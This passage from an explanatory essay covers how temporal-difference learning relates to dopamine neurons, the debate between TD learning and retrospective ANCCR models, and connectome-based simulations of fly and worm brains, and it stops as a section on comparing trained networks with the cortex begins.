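The error moves backwards from the juice, through the pause, to the light. If the experimenter withholds the juice on the eleventh trial, the error when the juice was due is almost exactly −1. With a discount of 0.9 instead of 1, the value of the light would settle at 0.9, because the juice comes a step later.

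In 1992 computer scientists used the method to teach a program to play backgammon, and the program reached human level on the modest computers of the time.

### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

Wolfram Schultz had meanwhile been recording from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Schultz and colleagues described three cases:

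- **Unexpected juice.** Before the monkey had learned the task, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived.
- **Expected juice.** After several days of training, the neurons fired a burst when the light came on and did not respond to the juice.
- **Missing juice.** If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than their normal background rate at the moment when the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing in between marked the time.

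These are the positive, zero and negative TD errors of the example. When a fully expected drop of juice came half a second early or late, the neurons again fired a burst when it arrived. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons behaved in these ways. Their bursts did not differ between apple and juice, and neither a puff of air on the hand nor salt water in the mouth produced the same bursts.

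Montague et al. (1996) had set out the link between dopamine and prediction a year earlier. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Read Montague later recalled that the initial primate study was rejected seven times before it was published.

To reproduce the well-timed dip, Schultz and colleagues had to give their model a separate weight for each moment after the light, as if a row of neurons took turns firing while the monkey waited. They acknowledged that "virtually nothing is known" about how the brain represents a stimulus over such periods. They also noted that a single-number error does not indicate the kind of reward, so an animal that relied on it alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

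The basic finding has held up in other tasks and species. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps in which the responses of monkey neurons closely followed the calculated TD error from one step to the next. Other experimenters have used optogenetics, which switches genetically altered neurons on or off with light, to test whether dopamine causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, and the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. This shows that dopamine can drive learning, but it does not settle what the signal means, since a theory in which dopamine only marks an event as worth learning about would predict the same result.

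### Distributional reinforcement learning

In 2020 researchers at the AI company DeepMind looked for evidence that the brain uses a newer idea from machine learning. Standard TD learning estimates the average reward, which can be misleading. If a cue leads to either nothing or 10 drops of water, with equal probability, the learner comes to predict 5 drops, an amount that never arrives.

Distributional reinforcement learning uses many learners, each of which predicts the reward but weights good and bad surprises differently. Suppose the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10 drops, and one learner corrects its prediction upwards three times as strongly as downwards. Its prediction settles at 7.5 drops, where an upward error of 2.5, counted three times, balances a downward error of 7.5. A learner with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. If 5 drops arrive instead, the error is −2.5 for the optimistic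 learner and +2.5 for the pessimistic one. Together, many such learners represent the whole range of possible rewards. In deep learning systems, the method can improve performance by a factor of two or more.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues reasoned that if the brain uses this method, the same reward should excite some dopamine neurons and suppress others. They tested this in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), using existing mouse recordings from a Harvard laboratory.

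In one task, six mice received water in seven randomly chosen amounts, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When 5 microlitres arrived, 13 of the 40 recorded cells fired significantly above their background rate and 10 fired significantly below it. The amount at which a cell switched from a negative to a positive response varied widely between cells, and estimates of it from one half of the data predicted those from the other half. In another task, five mice smelled odours that signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of water. Of 31 cells, 10 responded optimistically to the 50 per cent odour and 9 responded pessimistically, whereas chance would have produced about three.

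The most telling result linked two separate measurements. If a cell responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones, its response also tended to switch sign at a larger reward, as in the example above. The researchers could also reconstruct the approximate distribution of rewards from the cells' responses.

Most of the cells were recorded in different sessions, so differences in their optimism could have reflected mice expecting more water on some days. But Dabney and colleagues found no relationship between a cell's optimism and how eagerly the mice licked before the water came. They also found both optimistic and pessimistic cells in a single mouse. However, their larger data set had only 40 cells. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* provides independent support, reporting a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate cortex.

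How the brain produces the asymmetry remains unknown. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* proposes a different mechanism. Another candidate involves the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of its dopamine. One group of neurons there learns mainly from positive errors and another mainly from negative ones. The models in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* leave open whether the brain combines the two groups' values before it calculates an error.

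The discovery helped neuroscientists more than AI engineers, because the method already worked in machines. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson overstated the engineers' gain when they wrote in a DeepMind post, *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (2020), that the discovery "validates" the method for AI. An earlier study of dopamine had mentioned differences between cells only in a footnote, and others had treated them as measurement error. An idea from AI gave researchers a reason to look at these differences again.

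### Learning by looking back

The strongest rival theory reverses the direction of learning. In TD learning, an animal estimates how much reward will follow a cue. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that after something important happens, the animal searches its memory for what came before. In their model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), dopamine marks events whose causes are worth finding.

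The two directions can give very different numbers. Suppose a tone sounds 10 times and a drop of sugar water follows each time, but the animal also gets 30 drops with no tone. The forward figure is 100 per cent, because sugar water follows every tone, but the backward figure is only 25 per cent, because a tone preceded 10 of the 40 drops. An animal can convert the backward figure into the forward one with Bayes' rule, by multiplying it by the ratio of drops to tones: 0.25 × 40/10 = 1. ANCCR also compares the backward figure with the figure expected by chance, so a cue that is always present does not count as a cause.

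Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, in mice. They designed 11 tests for which the two theories made different predictions, and reported that ANCCR did better in all of them. Four of the tests show the range:

| Test | Simple TD model | ANCCR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice get their first drops of sugar water, at random times | Response to sugar falls slightly with experience | Response rises | It rose in every mouse |
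| The wait between cue and sugar grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
| The cue continues but the sugar stops | Response to the cue falls to zero as the mice stop licking | Response outlasts the licking | It outlasted the licking |
| The cue sounds again during the wait for sugar | Dopamine dips at the second cue | Dopamine rises, but less than before | It rose, but less than before |

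The first result is especially hard to explain with the standard theory. A prediction error is largest when a reward is completely unexpected, so the first drops should have produced the largest response. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they probably weren't just gradually learning that they liked sugar.

A later finding about the spacing of rewards challenges most TD models, which predict that an animal will learn more in an hour if it experiences more pairings of cue and reward. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times less often, mice learn about ten times as much from each one, so their total learning in an hour stays the same. A model of retrospective learning accounts for the result.

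### The defence of prediction errors

Defenders of TD learning reply that Jeong and colleagues refuted only one simple version of it. In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, the Harvard neuroscientist Naoshige Uchida argued that TD learning is a broad class of models, and that versions with suitable settings can explain some of the new data. Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud neuroscience programme, made a similar point in The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward*. His group found that prediction-error models could explain most of the results.

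Uchida also pointed to findings that are hard to explain with ANCCR. His group had put mice in a virtual-reality corridor and suddenly moved them closer to a reward or further away. Dopamine briefly rose when the mice were moved forward and fell when they were moved back, as it should if the signal follows the change in value, V(t + 1) − V(t). When his group ran ANCCR on the same experiment, the model did not reproduce this pattern. ANCCR also does not easily explain why omitting a reward lowers dopamine more when the reward was 90 per cent likely than when it was 10 per cent likely.

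Vijay Namboodiri, who led the work on ANCCR, thinks this defence makes the theory too hard to refute. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, he objected that modellers can adjust the theory almost without limit by choosing which "states" an animal distinguishes. He wrote that no single version explains all the findings that researchers credit to the family.

His example is the dopamine ramp, a steady climb in dopamine that occurs in some tasks as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. In the simple model, each error raises the values that come before it, so the ramp should disappear with training, as the error during the pause does in the table above. Modellers can produce a stable ramp by assuming that value rises more and more steeply near the goal. *A new dual-process theory solves the mystery of dopamine ramps* (Petrova, 2026) describes another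 model, which combines two kinds of learning. Namboodiri complains that some of these explanations share little beyond the name "prediction error".

Both sides find some experiments hard to interpret. Qian and colleagues weakened the link between a cue and a reward by giving mice extra rewards. The link weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when they had their own cue. This favours forward prediction, because a reward with its own cue is less surprising. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* offers a retrospective explanation, in which the mice partly treat the two cues as the same. This is possible, but it gives ANCCR some of the flexibility that Namboodiri criticises in its rival.

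The defenders' best new evidence is a circuit that could do the subtraction, described in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a 2025 preprint from Uchida's laboratory. According to Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, the team stimulated neurons in the mouse striatum whose activity rises with expected reward. Dopamine neurons responded with a burst, followed by delayed inhibition. If the input represents value, the burst corresponds to the newer estimate and the inhibition to the older one, so the dopamine neurons roughly compute the difference between them. The relative strength of the burst and the inhibition might also set the discount γ. The circuit worked in mice that had received no training, which suggests it is present before learning begins.

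Namboodiri told Mesa that the result does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, because his model also involves a difference between the values of the present and previous states. Kauê Costa, who was not involved in the work, wanted to see whether stimulating the circuit changes what mice choose.

### Errors about more than reward

Both theories may apply to only some dopamine neurons. In 2019 Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze and found that some responded to visual cues, movements or other features of the task. Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton theorist on the project, had expected the standard model to fit. He and his colleagues now propose that each neuron calculates a prediction error from its own limited set of inputs, and that the full error appears only in the population as a whole.

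Other dopamine neurons seem to respond to different kinds of error. Those that reach the tail of the striatum respond to threats. Researchers have also found "action prediction errors" there, which concern what the animal does and help to build up movements that neither threat nor reward explains. In songbirds, dopamine signals errors in the bird's own singing. These signals depend on the situation. When a female answered a male's song, his dopamine neurons responded to her call and stopped responding to water or to his own performance.

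Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*, concede that the original theory is "probably too simple" but argue that an extended version of prediction error can explain much of this. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, describe a newer experiment that supports the core of the theory. In it, dopamine drove learning through a prediction error, not simply by making the reward seem more valuable. Dudhabhate and Costa are less sure that extensions will be enough, because dopamine also supports learning without any reward. They expect researchers either to improve the TD theory substantially or to abandon it.

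### How much the two fields share

In Marr's terms, the TD equation belongs to the middle level, because it specifies a procedure for predicting reward. ANCCR is a different procedure for much the same problem, so if Namboodiri is right, brains and TD-trained machines solve that problem differently. The experiments with sudden jumps in virtual reality, together with the circuit in the striatum, make it more likely that some dopamine neurons do compute something close to the TD error. Even if they do, nobody knows how the brain keeps track of time between a cue and a reward, or how different regions use the signal they receive.

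The algorithm's match with animal brains is also unsurprising, because Sutton and Barto based it partly on the behaviour of animals. As with convolutional networks, machines that use the algorithm would work just as well if the theory of the brain turned out to be wrong.

Distributional learning is better evidence for a shared science, because AI researchers developed it for machines and it then predicted a pattern that neuroscientists had overlooked. Dabney and colleagues suggested a harder test of the theory, stimulating only the optimistic or only the pessimistic dopamine neurons while an animal learns. If the theory is right, this should change the range of rewards the animal expects and its attitude to risk.

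## From 2005: simulating neural tissue

The theory of dopamine links brains and machines through an equation that leaves out nearly all of a neuron's physical detail. Since 2005, other researchers have tried to simulate that detail on computers. A neural simulation uses a model of neurons and their connections to calculate how the neurons' activity changes over time. If such programs could perceive, learn and act as animals do, neuroscientists and AI researchers would have the same kind of object to study. The closest attempts so far are models of the fruit fly. In 2026, however, a deliberately absurd model showed that a simulation can produce realistic behaviour even with the wrong brain.

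### From ion channels to the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

A simulated neuron consists mainly of a voltage, the electrical difference between the inside and outside of the cell, which the program updates in small time steps. Models differ in how much of the cell they include.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley set the standard for detailed models in 1952, after experiments on the giant axon of the squid. A neuron's membrane contains channels that let through sodium, potassium or other charged atoms. The current through one kind of channel equals its conductance, a measure of how open the channels are, times the gap between the present voltage and the voltage at which the flow would stop. The conductances depend on the voltage. A small rise in voltage opens sodium channels, the sodium that enters raises the voltage further, and the cell produces a spike, or electrical impulse. The sodium channels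 then shut, while potassium flows out and brings the voltage down. The spike follows from these equations, so the programmer does not need a separate rule for when the cell fires.

A more detailed version divides the cell's branches into short compartments, each with its own channels, and calculates the current between neighbours. It can reproduce electrical events inside a single dendrite, such as those that let it compute exclusive-or. Some models have thousands of compartments, but *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of attempts to model whole brains, says two to five may be enough in many situations (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

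All these models have many adjustable numbers. Researchers used to tune them by hand until the simulated spikes resembled recorded ones. Later they turned to genetic algorithms, which try many settings, keep the best and vary them again. Some newer simulators fit models of real neurons with backpropagation, a training method that became suspect as a theory of the brain after Crick criticized it. A model that fits well can still be wrong, because different combinations of channels may produce almost the same recording.

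The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron leaves out both the channels and the branches. It treats the cell as a single point that collects input and gradually loses it:

τ du/dt = −u + RI

Here u is the voltage above its resting level, I is the incoming current and R is the resistance of the membrane. The time constant τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and sets u back to zero. To run the model, a computer repeats one short calculation, in which Δt is the length of a time step:

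new u = u + (Δt/τ) × (RI − u)

With a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a time step of 5 milliseconds, the voltage moves a quarter of the way towards RI at each step. In the table below, the neuron starts at rest and has a threshold of 10 millivolts.

| Time (ms) | Steady input, RI = 16 mV | Same input, switched off after 10 ms | Weak input, RI = 8 mV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
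| 10 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 3.50 |
| 15 | 9.25 | 5.25 | 4.63 |
| 20 | 10.94: spike, then reset to 0 | 3.94 | 5.47 |

The weak input never makes the neuron fire, however long it lasts, because the voltage cannot rise above 8 millivolts. Real simulations usually take much smaller steps, of about a tenth of a millisecond. In a network, the current comes from the spikes of other neurons, and each connection has a weight that is positive if it excites the receiving neuron and negative if it inhibits it. The model thus resembles the McCulloch-Pitts neuron, except that inputs arriving at different moments can add up before they leak away.

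The simplification greatly reduces the computation needed. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond at 4 to 40 for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, against a few hundred to well over a thousand for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. Nobody knows how much detail a faithful model of a brain needs. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would require anywhere from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail.

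### Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project and Fugaku

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss technical university EPFL, began the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005. The plan was to build a detailed digital copy of a small piece of rat cortex and work up to whole brains. Markram and colleagues published the main result in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015). Their model covered about 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, in an area that handles touch. It contained about 31,000 neurons of 207 types and about 37 million synapses.

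The researchers had measured only a small sample of cells and had no map of their connections. They filled the virtual tissue with copies and variants of the measured cells. The program marked a possible synapse wherever a branch that sends signals passed close to one that receives them, then removed enough of these candidates to match the numbers found in experiments. The simulation reproduced several earlier experiments without further tuning. It also suggested that a small change in the calcium around the cells could switch the network between scattered and synchronised firing.

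That result was about tissue, and the virtual cortex had no images to interpret and no body to control, so AI researchers could use little of it. Its wiring was also a statistical estimate, which could be right on average but wrong in the particular connections that let an animal tell one touch from another.

In a 2009 talk, Markram said that a detailed model of the human brain could be built within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which he led, as one of two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. The project's goal was to combine existing knowledge of the brain in computer models and simulate the whole human brain. It promised that this work would lead to new medicine and new kinds of computer.

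In July 2014 more than 150 scientists signed an open letter to the European Commission threatening to boycott the project, and hundreds more added their names. They objected that its focus was too narrow, after its leaders had removed much of cognitive neuroscience from the core programme, and that a few people controlled its decisions and money. Many neuroscientists also thought it was too early to simulate the human brain, because more computing power could not make up for measurements that had not been made. A mediation committee largely sided with the critics in 2015. The project replaced its three-person executive board, Markram lost control, and its managers shifted the emphasis to shared data and tools.

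The project ended in 2023 after spending about €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. It had not simulated a human brain, but its researchers had produced a detailed atlas of the brain, a platform for sharing data and models, and personalised models that doctors began to test for planning epilepsy surgery. They had also developed two computers designed to run spiking neurons. Apart from the computers, these results are mostly useful to neuroscience and medicine.

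In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a model of the whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had almost 10 million neurons, roughly 300 times as many as the 2015 Blue Brain model, and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. Fugaku took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The model's neurons had branches and ion channels, but its synapses did not change with experience, and the team had no complete map of a mouse's cortex to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, describe simulations of mammalian brains as still proofs of concept.

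### How AI traced the neurons of a fly

A connectome replaces the statistical estimate with a map of actual neurons and synapses. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first one, for the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. They cut worms into extremely thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and followed every branch from one picture to the next by hand. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost at $16,500 per neuron in today's money.

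In October 2024, FlyWire, a project based at Princeton, published a map of an adult female fly's brain with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. When researchers traced neurons by hand in images of a whole fly brain in 2018, each neuron took 11.2 hours on average. At that rate, tracing every neuron in FlyWire's map would have taken one person about 780 years, working 2,000 hours a year. AI did most of the tracing instead, and people spent about 33 person-years checking the results.

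Software first lines up the photographs, because a small misalignment can make a thin branch seem to vanish. Neural networks then identify which points in the stack of images belong to the same cell. One type, called a flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a neuron and spreads outwards until it reaches the membrane. The networks' main errors are splitting one neuron into pieces and merging two neurons into one. Human proofreaders look for both, and their corrections also provide training data for the next version of the software. Many of these programs are convolutional networks, which descend from Fukushima's network, but biologists use them here only as tools for finding boundaries in photographs.

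AI also helped determine whether each synapse excites or inhibits, which the images do not directly show. A trained network predicted each neuron's chemical transmitter from the appearance of its synapses, and simulators rely on this prediction for the sign of every connection.

The FlyWire map stops at the neck. The Harvard neurobiologist Rachel Wilson called earlier maps like it "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior*. In June 2026, *Nature* published a map by Wilson and colleagues of another female's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord followed in September. It has 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Biologists can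 now compare the sexes synapse by synapse, as MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) explains.

The cost has fallen to about $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. Mammals remain much harder because their neurons are larger and have more complicated branches. Correcting just the part of a mouse neuron's axon near the cell body can take around 40 hours, and proofreading an entire mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion at 2025 prices. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a new AI system, PATHFINDER, speeds up proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images. If that holds for other data, progress in AI will largely determine when anyone maps a whole mouse brain.

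### Models built on the fly's wiring

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a running model in 2024. As Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, describe it, each of the model's roughly 127,400 neurons is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times one global constant, and its sign depends on the predicted transmitter. The researchers fitted only the constant, setting it so that firing the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second brought MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the mouthparts, to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

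The team then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the effects with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 per cent were correct. Most concerned feeding and the grooming of the antennae, such as which neurons respond to a taste or can make a fly extend its mouthparts. The figure covers only these predictions, not the fly's behaviour or neural activity as a whole. It is also hard to judge without knowing how often the correct answer was "no effect", because a model that always gave that answer could score well if most neurons did nothing in a test.

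Still, the success is striking for such a simple model. Its neurons are silent without input, and all have the same electrical properties. It leaves out gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and most of the effects of chemicals such as dopamine. It also produced a new finding, that a little-studied group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. The wiring evidently determines a good deal of what happens along short paths from the senses to the muscles.

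Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used a connectome and machine learning to model part of the fly's visual system, in which similar circuits repeat across the field of view, much as a convolutional network repeats its weights. Their network had about 45,000 neurons in 721 columns. The connectome determined which neurons were connected and by how many synapses, but it did not include the resting voltage of each cell type, how quickly each type responded or how strong its synapses were. The researchers found values for these by training the network to detect motion in scenes from an animated film.

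The model's cells came to behave like real ones, although the researchers had not trained it to match recordings from flies. Some responded to brightening and others to darkening, and two well-known types, T4 and T5, responded to particular directions of movement. When the researchers altered the wiring or the signs of the synapses, the match got much worse. Neither the wiring nor the task was enough alone, which makes this one of the better arguments for a shared science. The researchers used an engineer's training method with a biologist's map and a guess about what the circuit is for, and recovered properties that physiologists had measured separately. The guess was unusually safe, though, because decades of experiments had already shown that these cells detect motion.

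A connectome can also lead researchers to a mechanism they did not know. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025), Pugliese, Chou and colleagues simulated the fly's nerve cord to look for the neurons that produce the rhythm of walking. A central pattern generator is a circuit that keeps oscillating even when its input does not, and they identified a small candidate that experimenters can test.

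### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and presented it as an embodied brain emulation. The virtual fly combined Shiu and colleagues' brain model with an existing physical simulation of a fly's body. Because the FlyWire map does not include the nerve cord, separate software had to turn the activity of the brain's output neurons into leg movements.

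"Emulation" is a stronger claim than "simulation". Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs. An emulation must also do so for the same internal reasons, at a stated level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. An emulation would use the brain's own trace of the memory, or report that there was none. The survey's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, discloses that Shiu owns shares in Eon, so one of the people who helped define the term has a financial interest in its use.

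Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how much a realistic body movement reveals about the brain behind it. In *The digital sphinx*, published in eLife in August 2026, they gave a fly's body the connectome of a worm (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026). The worm has no legs and moves by wriggling. It has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs.

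The model worked as a loop:

1. **From body to brain.** The simulated body had 148 sensor signals, which reported the angles of its legs and body and how fast they were changing. The researchers mixed these at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, whether those cells normally detect touch, chemicals or anything else.
2. **Inside the worm's network.** The signals spread through all 302 neurons. The connectome set the strength and sign of each connection, and the researchers trained none of them. The neurons had graded activity, since most worm neurons do not produce spikes.
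3. **From brain to body.** An artificial neural network read the activity of the worm's 140 motor neurons and controlled 42 simulated motors in the fly's legs. The researchers trained this network with deep reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for copying the joint movements of real walking flies.

The resulting creature walked like a fly, with realistic leg angles and coordination. Brunton and colleagues nevertheless call the model "scientifically meaningless" and argue that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's neurons. All the learning took place in the artificial network at the output, and the worm's neurons only had to supply activity varied enough for that network to use. Engineers use the same effect in reservoir computing, where they feed signals into a fixed network and train only the part that reads its activity.

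An observation supports a model only if it would be less likely were the model wrong. A virtual fly's body can walk realistically with a brain from the wrong kind of animal, so realistic walking is very weak evidence that the fly has the right brain. The same worry applies to other models with powerful trained parts. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fly's connectome as the structure of a controller, which is trained by deep reinforcement learning to move a virtual body. Finding out whether the biology matters in such a model requires comparing it with equally well-trained models whose wiring is wrong.

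The experiment also weakens the case for the "embodied Turing test", which Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed in 2023 as a standard for success. A virtual animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a real animal's. The sphinx copied only one kind of movement, which it had been trained on, so it might well fail in unfamiliar situations. A broader test would make it harder to build a wrong model that passes, but it would still not show that the model's internal parts correspond to those of an animal.

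AI researchers and neuroscientists can build the same program and disagree completely about whether it worked. An engineer who wanted a walking machine would consider the sphinx a success and hardly care where its wiring came from, but a biologist learns nothing from it about worms or flies.

Brunton and colleagues still think virtual animals can be useful if modellers meet certain conditions. The connectome's inputs and outputs must be connected to the correct sensors and muscles, which will require experimenters to identify thousands of sensory and motor neurons. The bodies need more realistic muscles, senses and skeletons. Modellers should also work closely with experimenters and make predictions that a feasible experiment could refute. A model that makes such predictions can be valuable even if its parts are imperfect. Swapping the simulated brains and bodies of related species might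 one day reveal how the species diverged, but only after much more development and testing.

### A fly brain without training

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model of 172,433 cells from the female brain-and-nerve-cord map. It kept every setting of Shiu and colleagues' model. It did not use the trained network that made the sphinx walk, and fixed rules linked it to the body. Smells and approaching objects made the sensory neurons fire, and the firing of the leg motor neurons moved the legs.

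Twenty simulated flies, which differed in their random inputs and starting conditions, each explored nine arenas with a total of 32 odour sources behind walls. The main comparison was with a rewired brain, in which every neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but had different partners.

| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired brain | 18% |
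| Mushroom body removed (a region for learning about smells) | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| Earlier leg commands replayed without the senses | 2% |

The wiring clearly matters in this model, unlike in the sphinx, but the rules that link it to the body still contain important assumptions. Minnick and colleagues let neurons from the mushroom body help set how sharply the fly turned, so removing that region was almost bound to ruin its navigation. The stepping also came from a rule, which sometimes got the direction wrong. Stronger activity on one side turned the virtual fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. The virtual fly's success in reaching the odours is therefore good evidence that the wiring carries useful signals from nose to legs, but weaker evidence that real flies find food the same way.

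The researchers ran more informative tests without the body. They chose 15 pathways with known roles in real flies and wrote down in advance what would count as success. To pass, a pathway also had to stop working in the rewired brain. Seven passed, including the one by which sugar activates MN9 and the one by which bitter tastes suppress that response. The sugar result is not fully independent, because Shiu and colleagues had used the same pathway to set the strength of their simulated synapses. Four other pathways worked only partly or under special conditions, and four failed.

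One partial success involved the giant fibre, a large neuron that makes a fly jump away from danger. In the map it has only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neuron for the jump, and its spikes had no effect on that neuron. Real flies also have gap junctions between these cells, which the map leaves out. When the researchers added an electrical link equivalent to about 100 synapses on each side, the signal reached the motor neuron.

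The model's sense of smell was also wrong at first. Any odour activated about 68 per cent of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent smells in the mushroom body, while only 5 to 10 per cent respond in a living fly. The researchers had to reduce the output of one class of neurons to 15 per cent of what the map implied to get into that range. Another neuron excited its targets when it should have inhibited them, because AI had predicted the wrong transmitter. These failures are useful to biologists because they point to missing facts. Training the whole network until the fly reached its food might have hidden the failures.

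### What a wiring map leaves out

Similarly, biologists have had the worm's connectome for 40 years and still cannot fully predict its activity. Minnick and colleagues note that signals measured in living worms do not spread as the anatomy predicts.

According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, even a minimal emulation must include nearly all of a brain's neurons, an accurate connectome and different types of cell. Each cell must be at least as detailed as a point neuron, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire model, and the program must track activity on the timescale of spikes. The threshold for a whole brain is 90 per cent of its neurons in the full survey, but 95 per cent on the survey's website. Shiu and colleagues' model has about 91 per cent of the neurons in the final FlyWire map, so it meets only the lower threshold. The criteria do not require a minimal emulation to make accurate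 predictions.

A model of a fly's brain now fits on one graphics processor, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle for small animals. A model of a mouse's brain would need one to two terabytes of memory, more than any single processor had in 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the models as "severely data-constrained". Recordings have covered about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, usually at 1 to 30 images a second, whereas some fly neurons can fire more than 200 times a second. Researchers rarely have both a wiring map and recordings from the same animal. Even with both, many different models may fit the recorded activity if researchers only observe it and don't manipulate it.

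To choose between those models, experimenters have to stimulate one neuron and measure its effect on others. They can use the connectome to decide which pairs to test first. A fly's 140,000 neurons form nearly 20 billion ordered pairs, but only about 0.01 per cent of pairs share a synapse. If direct effects occur only between those, experimenters would have about 2 million pairs to test. AI can help analyse the results, and networks trained on recordings can predict some activity without a wiring map, but experimenters still have to take the missing measurements in living animals.

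A few groups compute with living neurons instead of simulating them, so they do not need to know every property of the cells. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. Electrical signals indicated where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a regular signal after a hit and random noise after a miss. The cultures kept the ball in play somewhat longer as a session went on. The team called them sentient, and other researchers strongly objected. In 2023 Feng Guo's group at Indiana University used a brain organoid, a small ball of human brain tissue grown from stem cells, as the fixed network in a reservoir computer. The system learned to distinguish the voices of eight speakers with about 78 per cent accuracy, but conventional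 software did the final sorting. Both experiments show that living tissue can take part in a computation, but neither group could tell from its cells how they did it. A biological computer therefore does not by itself explain intelligence any better than a trained network does.

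## 2012 to 2021: trained networks as models of the brain

The builders of neural simulations start from a brain's parts and hope that the right behaviour will follow. In the 2010s, other neuroscientists started from the behaviour. They took networks that could already recognise objects or predict words and compared the activity inside them with activity in a brain. Some of these networks predicted the firing of neurons better than any model neuroscientists had designed for the purpose.

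### What changed in 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They had trained it with backpropagation on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. With five guesses allowed per picture, AlexNet missed the correct label about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Most computer-vision researchers soon switched to deep networks.

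Monkeys and people recognise objects using a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream. It begins in V1, the primary visual cortex, where many cells detect edges, and runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Some IT cells respond to faces or other complex objects, even when the object moves or turns. Existing models of V1 could predict quite well how a cell would respond to a new picture, but neuroscientists had not managed this for V4 or IT. No model of the ventral stream could recognise objects as well as a monkey, either. A network that could recognise objects was therefore worth comparing with the cortex, layer by layer.

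### How to compare a network with a neuron

No unit in a network corresponds to any particular neuron. Researchers get around this by combining many units into a stand-in for each neuron:

predicted response = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

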